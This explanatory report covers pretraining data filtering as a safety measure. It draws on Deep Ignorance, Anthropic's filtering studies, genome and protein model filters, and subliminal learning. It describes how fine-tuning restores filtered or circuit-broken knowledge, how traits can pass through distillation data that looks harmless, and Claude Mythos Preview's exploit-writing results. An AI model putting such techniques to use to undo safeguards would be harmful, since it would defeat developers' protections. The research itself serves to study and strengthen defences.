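Texts that discuss a danger in order to prevent it also need different treatment. DATE-LM counted it as an error when a method flagged a refusal as unsafe, because refusals teach a model to behave safely. But a report that explains a software flaw so that others can repair it may teach the model as much about the flaw as an attacker's notes would. A safety classifier that judges texts by their intent could miss such reports entirely, even though this kind of classifier did very well at finding unsafe conversations.

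## Training models with and without the dangerous material

An attribution score predicts how a model would behave if it were trained without a given text. In controlled pretraining, researchers measure this by training that model and comparing it with one trained on the full corpus. If nothing else differs between the two training runs, the missing text caused any difference in the models' behavior. Researchers can also remove every text on a topic at once, which avoids the problem of duplicates.

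### What the comparison must hold fixed

A model trained only on the text left after filtering would get fewer tokens and less compute, and would probably be slightly worse at everything, including the hazardous questions. Researchers therefore train the filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of text. To replace the deleted text, they can train the filtered model on some of the remaining text twice or start with a larger pool of documents.

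The experiment always measures the effect of swapping one set of texts for another, so the choice of replacement text affects the result. If sports news replaces virology papers, the filtered model will lose some general biology along with the virology. If other biology papers replace them, the model may keep the general biology and even learn some virology from the replacements.

Chance also affects the scores, because a model's starting parameters and the order of its training texts are random. Using the same random seed for both models helps only partly, since removing documents changes the order of everything that follows. The reliable remedy is to train several models on each corpus and average their scores, as Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues did with their 400 small models. Researchers can rarely afford more than one model per corpus when the models have billions of parameters, so they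 have to judge whether the gap between two models' scores is larger than chance would produce.

### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025, reports the most detailed public experiment of this kind. The team came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Mid-training used the other 50 billion, half of them web text and half scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. Each model took about five days to train on 128 advanced chips, and the contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

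The models had the same architecture and training settings and differed only in their data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, gives this as the team's basis for causal claims.

The filter has two stages:

1. A program checks every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, more than 90 percent of the corpus, stay in.
2. A small language model, trained as a classifier, reads the flagged documents and removes those it judges to contain the target knowledge.

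On a test set of labeled documents, the word list caught 98 percent of the relevant ones, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. The team's "strong filter" skips the second stage and removes everything the list flags, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the mid-training documents. The "weak filter" treats the pretraining data the same way but uses both stages on the mid-training data, and removed 4.96 percent of it. To keep the share of scientific text similar, the team replaced those mid-training documents with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had approved. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

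### What the filtered models lost

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Each of its 1,273 questions has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

In the multiple-choice form, the model is given the question and all four answers. In the cloze form, it is given only the question, so it cannot compare the answers. The researchers then calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each form, excluding questions unsuitable for that form. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

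| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Both stages (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

On the cloze form of WMDP-Bio, the filtered models scored close to chance. On the multiple-choice form, they lost only a third to a half of the points that the unfiltered model scored above chance. EleutherAI's summary that the best filters reduced WMDP-Bio scores to "near-random chance" therefore fits only the cloze results.

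Each row shows results from a single model, so chance could explain the small differences between the filters. Chance is unlikely to explain the main result, because all four filtered models scored at least 6 points below the unfiltered one on multiple choice and at least 9 points below it on cloze questions.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The paper reports two different LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1 and 51.9, so much of that gain may be noise.

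A tendency to refuse also can't explain the lower WMDP-Bio scores, since nobody had trained these models to refuse. The filter might instead have removed many exam-style texts, leaving the models with little practice at multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice texts, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

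However, the filter was unusually well matched to the test. WMDP-Bio's questions are based on a collection of scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues used the same collection to build the filter's word list and train its classifier. A developer who filters for real hazards does not know in advance which questions people will ask.

The experiment shows that the correct answers depended on texts about the topic. But because the filter removed close copies, semantic duplicates and background reading together, the experiment can't show whether the unfiltered model was reciting those texts or generalizing from them. To find out, researchers would have to train more models, such as one whose corpus lacked only the close copies.

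### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Someone who knew no biology and always picked the longest answer would score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger language models the four answers to each question without the question, and the models chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 if they had been guessing independently.

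The team set these 405 questions aside. The table shows how much they had raised the scores.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The weak-filter model scored 16 points above chance on the whole test, but only 9 points above chance on the 868 questions that remained after the guessable ones were removed. Including the guessable questions therefore nearly doubled its apparent knowledge.

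But the guessable questions measure more than test-taking tricks. Filtering lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, more than on the other questions. A model that relied only on tricks such as choosing the longest answer would have lost nothing. Knowing some biology probably helps a model reject implausible answers even when it hasn't seen the question. Setting these questions aside therefore discards some evidence of real knowledge.

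Another experiment by the same team gives a further reason to distrust the scores. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific papers with false information and added these versions to the mid-training data, hoping to make a filtered model even less knowledgeable. Its WMDP-Bio scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the model enough vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions.

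### Relearning the material and reading it in the prompt

To check that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that trains a model after pretraining to scramble its internal activations whenever a chosen topic comes up.

The team then fine-tuned all the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-breaking models soon did better on WMDP-Bio. Since the articles were not about the topic, the knowledge must still have been in those models' weights. The filtered models did not improve, which is good evidence that they had never learned the material.

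In a harder test, the team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, on the 24,453 papers that WMDP-Bio's creators had collected on the topic. The circuit-breaking models returned to the unfiltered model's level early in the training. The filtered models learned some of the material but were still below that level at the end. By the team's count, the full run was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood.

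The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and questions, for example, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Supplying the information in the prompt was far more effective. The team had Claude write 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of papers from the same collection. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. They lacked the stored facts but could still read and use biological text. The team had asked for questions that a nonexpert could easily answer from the abstract, so the result does not show that the models could do anything more demanding with the information.

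In the 2025 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model with a search tool adds little risk, because a person could use the same tool directly. That argument is weaker for current AI agents, which can use what they find to carry out long technical tasks.

### Anthropic's filtering study

Also in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues described similar experiments at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models in a pair had the same number of training examples.

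Filtering lowered the score on WMDP multiple-choice questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. The team calls this a 33 percent reduction because it measures from the 25 percent that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. The 33 percent figure comes from one of several filter settings the team tried, so it may somewhat overstate the effect of filtering.

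By the same formula, the two main filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 and 46 percent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the full multiple-choice test. The two studies therefore agree more closely than a drop of 3 points and a fall to "near-random chance" suggest. Anthropic's unfiltered model, which the company describes only as medium-sized, also started with a smaller advantage. It scored well below what a person could get by always choosing the longest answer.

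The study also shows that a promising filter can fail. The team compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written in answer to harmless or hazardous questions. It scored each classifier by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of harmful documents the classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second step after the small model. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The 33 percent reduction came from using the small classifier alone.

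Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to compare the classifiers. Whatever the cause, someone who had tried only the two-step filter might have concluded that the hazardous documents did not matter. When controlled pretraining shows no effect, the filter may have missed the important texts.

### Filtering parts of documents

Filtering whole documents is crude, because one hazardous passage can sit in a long and otherwise harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, partly because Grosse and colleagues had found that influence varies widely between the tokens of a single document. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any truly dangerous capability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while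 keeping general biology.

A classifier labeled every token in the corpus as medical or not. In one version of the experiment, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. For comparison, Rathi and Radford also trained models on a corpus with whole medical documents removed.

They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

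slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well).

At 1.8 billion parameters, hiding the tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Predicting medical text is a favorable measure for hiding tokens, since the training deliberately skipped that text, but the largest models trained this way also did badly on other tests. They scored around chance on two medical exams, and their free-form answers to health questions were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. They lost a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in other subjects.

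The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly with compute than unfiltered models did. If a developer trained a filtered model with a million times the compute of the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and the slowdown stayed at 7,000, the result would match an unfiltered model trained with about 140 times the smaller model's compute. Such a model could know a lot of medicine. The slowdown would presumably be greater at that size, but nobody has measured it.

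Rathi and Radford also deliberately switched some of the labels, and even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. In large enough models, removing more text made up for a poor classifier, but it also somewhat weakened other abilities.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes joint work with the research company AE Studio, reports similar evidence about size. The method confines what a model learns about a topic to a separate set of neurons, which the developer can delete after training. At seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the neurons worked about as well as filtering the data. The gap between models with and without these neurons grew with size. These results, too, measure how well models predict text rather than how well they perform tasks.

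The method could greatly reduce the computation needed for controlled comparisons. With four topics, a single training run produced 16 versions of the model, one for every combination of topics kept or deleted. Anthropic has not tested the method at the scale of its leading models.

### The weak effect reported for gpt-oss

The evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, the largest of which has about 120 billion parameters. According to company documentation quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

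They attribute this finding to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The team mainly wanted to find out how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, so it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and included web browsing in the biology training. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability threshold in both areas.

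Casper and colleagues give no figures for the effect of the filter, and they note that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often do not publish how much data they removed. This is therefore much weaker evidence than the published experiments provide, but it comes from a far more capable model. There are several ways to reconcile the results.

OpenAI's filter may have been too narrow or inaccurate. Anthropic's failed two-step filter shows that a poor result can come from the filter itself. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too broadly, removing many harmless documents, whereas a company that sells a general assistant has reason to remove less. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering an entire field of science can create lasting ignorance, while filtering a niche topic does not seem to.

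Scale could also matter. A filter that catches 98 percent of the relevant documents will miss 2,000 out of 100,000, or 20,000 in a corpus ten times as large. A larger model may also learn more from each document that gets through, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models need more extensive filtering. The studies of models up to 5 billion parameters instead found that filtering became more effective as size increased. But they measured effectiveness relative to an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and a filtered model can fall further behind that baseline while still learning enough to be dangerous.

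The choice of test may be the simplest explanation. In *Deep Ignorance*, the weak-filter model seems to have lost nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on how the researchers tested it:

| Test | Share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing that was lost |
|---|---|
| Cloze questions | 84% |
| Multiple choice without the guessable questions | 50% |
| Multiple choice, all questions | 42% |
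| Questions with the relevant abstract in the prompt | Little |

A model that can browse the web is much like one with the abstract in its prompt. If OpenAI's researchers judged the filter by the browsing model's performance, *Deep Ignorance* suggests they would see a weak effect. This explanation doesn't assume that the filter was bad or that large models follow a different law.

OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing details of the filter and a comparison with an unfiltered model of the same size. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who cowrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies could afford such experiments but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

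### Could a more capable model work out what is missing?

Skeptics of filtering argue that it works only on models that aren't very capable. Someone who understands biology and chemistry well can work out much of what a missing textbook chapter contained. The skeptics say a sufficiently capable model would do the same, and that a developer could prevent this only by removing so much science from the training data that the model would no longer be useful to scientists.

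The models in *Deep Ignorance* had little opportunity to work anything out, because they answered without intermediate reasoning and, according to O'Brien and colleagues, were weaker than other open models of their size. The test also consists largely of factual questions. Intelligence doesn't help much with some of these, because nobody can deduce from general principles what a particular laboratory observed. Low scores on such questions are therefore compatible with the objection but don't support it.

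O'Brien and colleagues speculate that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of training documents, so removing those documents can remove the knowledge. They contrast this with tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge and which filtering has not reliably prevented. Their results fit this explanation, because the filtered models kept most of their knowledge in other areas but did not recover the missing facts from it.

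Rathi and Radford concede that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed documents or from examples in the prompt. They still consider filtering worthwhile because a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason at length about a hazardous task, which gives monitoring systems more text to check for problems. This is a reasonable defense of filtering as a safety measure, but in making it they accept that the model might work out the answer.

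The case for filtering is therefore stronger for facts than for methods, as the influence rankings by Ruis and colleagues had suggested. A direct test of the skeptics' objection would require two strong reasoning models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Both would get time to reason but no access to search, and the problems would have to be solvable without knowing an obscure fact. None of the filtering experiments described here was such a test.

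### From small models to frontier models

Some of these findings should carry over to larger models. No model can recall an arbitrary fact that its training data neither stated nor implied. The difference between hidden and missing knowledge should also persist, and so should the lesson that a filter can fail even when its classifier is accurate on a sample.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. If neither model in a pair can do a task, the difference between them is zero, however important the removed data would have been to a larger model. Researchers therefore test small models on medical exams and multiple-choice biology instead of the long, practical tasks that worry governments. A large effect on exam questions does not imply a large effect on those tasks. O'Brien and colleagues studied only text models of a single size, and in the 2025 version of the paper they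 left how the effect changes with scale to later research. Developers have since filtered the training data of much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a filtered model's score is hard to interpret without an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison.

A developer could train pairs of models at several sizes, predict the effect at the next size, and check the prediction. The models should go through the same post-training as the product, because the effect of pretraining data may appear only after reinforcement learning, as it did in the experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue.

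## Capabilities learned from data that looks harmless

A data filter removes texts that a word list or classifier flags as hazardous, but a model may still learn something hazardous from the texts that remain. Several harmless texts may together imply a fact that none of them states. Training on one subject may also improve a model's performance on a related one, and a model trained on another model's outputs may pick up some of that model's abilities. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, mostly with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

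### Naming a hidden city

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model could recover a deleted fact by combining hints from many documents. The team chose five large cities, including Paris, and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short examples per city that gave its distance or direction from known cities. One example put City 50337 at 16,900 kilometers from Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, and the team added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized.

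The hidden city's distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, leaves about two possible places, and a third usually rules out one of them. A few documents together therefore identify the city as Paris, although no single document does.

The team then asked the model which city the code name stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no step-by-step reasoning. It named the right city 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models. It could also use what it had inferred to choose a typical food of the hidden city from a list that included dishes from neighboring countries, giving the correct dish an average probability of 57 percent.

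This is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from information that was in its training data but is not in the prompt. GPT-3.5 seems to have worked out the city during training, because it essentially failed when the team put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead.

The ability was unreliable on other tasks. After training on inputs and outputs of simple functions, GPT-3.5 could often write down a definition such as x + 14, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When the examples came from an unlabeled mixture of two functions, it identified the pair more often than the baseline, but still rarely. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave to both. The two models may differ in design and training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size was the reason.

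Recovering a hazardous fact from a real corpus would be harder. In most of the tasks, a code name linked all the relevant examples, and the training data contained little else. In a real corpus, hints about a hazardous fact would share no label and would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together safety-relevant knowledge under these conditions. That judgment is out of date because today's models are far more capable, but no newer experiment provides an updated answer.

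Later research looked at what models know about themselves, which is relevant to safety but different from knowledge of weapons or software flaws. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes work by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models could describe a behavior they had learned from examples, although they had not been trained on any description of it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter has approved.

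### Genome models trained without certain viruses

Biological models provide a more realistic test because their developers have left out data they considered hazardous. A genome language model learns to predict DNA sequences much as an ordinary language model predicts text, and a protein language model does the same for the building blocks of proteins. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, describe two such models, both of which anyone can download and modify. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins.

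In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for how well such exclusions hold. The tests measure how well a model predicts the sequences of human-infecting viruses, the effects of mutations on those viruses, and the severity of influenza strains in mice. The team applied them to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

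For the first test, the team fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and tested it on relatives it had still not seen. When the model had trained on other species of the same genus, it took less than an hour of training on one advanced chip to predict an unseen species about as well as ordinary DNA from its original training data. Training on one genus helped much less with another genus of the same family. In one family, much longer training lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) on the unseen genus by about 20 percent. In the other family, it made no significant difference.

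Fine-tuning also improved predictions about mutations. The rank correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM 2, an older protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. Both correlations are low. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe Evo 2's predictions as too modest and unreliable for easy misuse.

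The team also tested Evo 2 without changing it, using a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a property, such as the effect of a mutation, from a model's internal activations. With a probe fitted to a small set of laboratory measurements on viruses, the correlation for the effects of mutations was 0.159, where 1 would be perfect. For the severity of influenza strains, it was 0.46. The researchers conclude that Evo 2 had probably acquired hazardous knowledge in pretraining despite the filter.

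The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The team fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model not trained on DNA sequences. The reported differences imply that Llama's correlations were about 0.10 for mutations and 0.26 for influenza, each more than half of Evo 2's. Much of the result therefore required no knowledge of genomes. The rest may reflect general patterns that Evo 2 learned from harmless organisms, but the probe also needed measurements from the viruses that the filter was meant to exclude.

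Black and colleagues tested how far the ability extends to an entirely unfamiliar virus. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of other human-infecting viruses and measured how well it identified mutations with a hazardous property. Its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a specialized tool. Fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria, which the original filter had allowed, gave no improvement over guessing.

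### Protein models with and without viruses

Neither of these studies could measure the filter's effect, because there is no Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data to compare it with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made that comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They used the ESM-2 design to train models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

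If a model can learn most of what it needs about viruses from harmless proteins, a large filtered model should do nearly as well as an unfiltered one. The table shows how much the rank correlation for mutation effects improved from the smallest model to the largest. The training data for the filtered models in this comparison excluded viral proteins but included their non-viral relatives.

| Proteins tested | Improvement with unfiltered data | Improvement without viral proteins |
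|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained 36 percent as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones. The margin of error is wide, from 13 to 60 percent, but the result suggests that some of the ability with viral proteins came from harmless data, though most did not. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found for medical text.

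The models also learned little about some viruses from data on others. When the team removed only certain viral families from the training data, a model with 650 million parameters got worse mainly at those families. This agrees with the weak transfer between genera in BioRiskEval.

In a clearer case of learning from approved data, the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

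The filter gave much less protection against someone who had the removed data. Fine-tuning on that data restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. That figure excludes the cost of finding suitable data, though most of the protein data is public. The team trained only one model per size and dataset, so some differences may be due to chance. The tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

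### Learning from another model's outputs

Harmless-looking data can also come from a model that already has the capability. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The student may learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, which contain more information. If the teacher's outputs discuss a hazardous subject, the student can learn from them as from any other text, and a content filter may catch them.

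Subliminal learning is harder to detect. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. They then trained a student model on these sequences, starting from the same base model as the teacher. The student also came to prefer owls.

Cloud's team offered a mathematical explanation, which in simplified form goes as follows. Both models start with parameters θ₀, and the teacher's extra training changes them to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output on some input with respect to its parameters. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs on that input differ by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by δ = ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number, the step size. It follows that

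Δ · δ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's parameters, whatever the input is about. The argument requires both models to start with the same parameters, and it does not guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait.

In experiments, a shared starting point helped but was not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred animal preferences between small Pythia models that differed in initial parameters, pretraining data order, or both. The table shows how often a student trained on number sequences preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and the typical increase in the animal's probability in those cases.

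| Teacher and student | Share of students above all comparisons | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Preferences also passed between models of different sizes and designs. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, the transfer worked for 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But some of that signal was related to the trait. In one version of the experiment, the team left animal names out of the probabilities the student learned from, and much less of the preference transferred.

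Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that shared initial parameters are required, but the later Pythia results contradict this. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of training a small add-on. It also largely disappeared when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with all parameters updated, though in a much smaller model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that misbehavior passed from teacher to student in this way is diffuse and its effects are modest.

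### Transferring a skill

Until recently, the evidence for subliminal learning concerned only tendencies, such as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) extended that evidence to skills. They created a small neural network with random parameters and trained a teacher model to predict the four numbers the network produces from any four inputs. No model could have learned this in pretraining, because the network was new. The teacher then answered general instructions and continued lists of words, and the team removed all digits and task-related words from its responses.

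A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this material explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. The best linear formula explained 27 percent, so the student had learned more than a linear trend. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned to answer with four numbers but explained none of the variation.

Text was enough to strengthen a skill that the student already had. The team trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training students on those answers raised their letter-counting scores from 27.3 to 44.1 percent. Students trained on answers from a model without the extra counting training scored 26.6 percent. When the team fine-tuned only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the counting teacher's students reached 59.8 percent. Nemotron,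 a student from a different model family, did not improve.

Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof. Someone who copies a commercial model usually sees only its text and starts from a different base model, and these skills did not transfer under those conditions. Transfer is a greater risk when a developer distills one of its own models into another version of the same model. Nobody has yet shown that a dangerous capability can pass through unrelated data.

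### Why scores for single documents can fail

As the example with the two 9s showed, adding up the effects of single training examples can understate their joint effect. It can also overstate it, if each document supplies only part of an answer. Let v(S) be the test score of a model trained on the rest of the corpus plus a set of documents S. For two documents i and j, the interaction is

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅),

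where ∅ means that the model trained on neither. If the interaction is zero, the effects of the two documents add up. It is positive if the documents help more together than they do separately, and negative if one can replace the other.

Suppose a test asks for a hidden value A, which is either 0 or 1. In the first case, one document states that A and B are different and another gives the value of B, so a model needs both to work out A. In the second case, two documents each state the value of A. The table gives an ideal learner's chance of answering correctly, in percent.

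| | Two clues | Two copies of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on neither | 50 | 50 |
| Trained on one | 50 | 100 |
| Trained on both | 100 | 100 |
| Effect of removing either one | −50 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single effects | −100 | 0 |
| True effect of removing both | −50 | −50 |

Adding the single effects doubles the importance of the clues and misses the importance of the copies completely.

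The hidden-city data combine both problems. The model can identify City 50337 as Paris only because of the documents about it. It needs several distances to locate the city, but it had thousands of examples, so deleting any one would hardly matter. An investigator who ranked the examples by the effect of removing each would probably find only tiny scores. Searching the documents for "Paris" would not turn up a statement that the two are the same place.

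The choice of test score matters too. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, models had to infer from single flips whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80 percent by 8/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3, so each head or tail shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount. But telling the two coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a score that counts only right and wrong answers may stay flat for a long time and then jump. An investigator should therefore measure the log-probability of the correct answer where possible, although this doesn't solve the problem of clues and copies.

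The same delay occurred in subliminal learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. When the student learned from the numbers without the teacher's probabilities, it first showed the behavior after about 3.4 million examples. Removing a few thousand of them would probably have made no visible difference.

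Investigators can avoid some of these errors by removing whole groups of documents, chosen by their source or by what they jointly imply. In the letter-counting experiment, replacing all the teacher's answers revealed their effect, even though none of them was about counting letters. Goodfire likewise removed all the responses written by four language models. Grouping by source requires the developer to record which model wrote each synthetic text, since this may not be clear from the text itself.

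### Evidence about severe capabilities

There is little evidence so far that severe capabilities arise from harmless data alone. The language-model experiments involved cities, arithmetic and letter counting. The biological models came closer to a real hazard, but their largest improvements required data on the excluded viruses or their close relatives. Even with that data, their predictions were weak.

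There is better evidence that a broad filter can keep a capability out of a model even when the model trains on harmless data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not regain the missing knowledge from ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the filtered protein models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on viruses as model size increased. Broader filters also had a larger effect in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, though with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many proteins made the loss of performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large.

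This evidence comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, which answered without explicit reasoning. It also mostly concerns specific knowledge, such as facts about biology or the patterns of a viral family, which a developer can separate fairly well from other data. Hacking is harder to separate, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities so closely tied to useful ones.

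## Where hacking skill in released models came from

Most of the evidence about where dangerous capabilities come from concerns small models, but two companies have said where the hacking skill of a very large model came from. One of them also trained a version with less security data for comparison. Their accounts cover both finding vulnerabilities (flaws in a program that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws to cause harm, for instance by taking control of someone else's machine).

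### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it gave only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it. One test used flaws in the part of Firefox that runs a web page's code, with the browser's outer defenses left out. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from these flaws, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, the models tried to cause the most severe crash they could in about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 did not gain full control of any.

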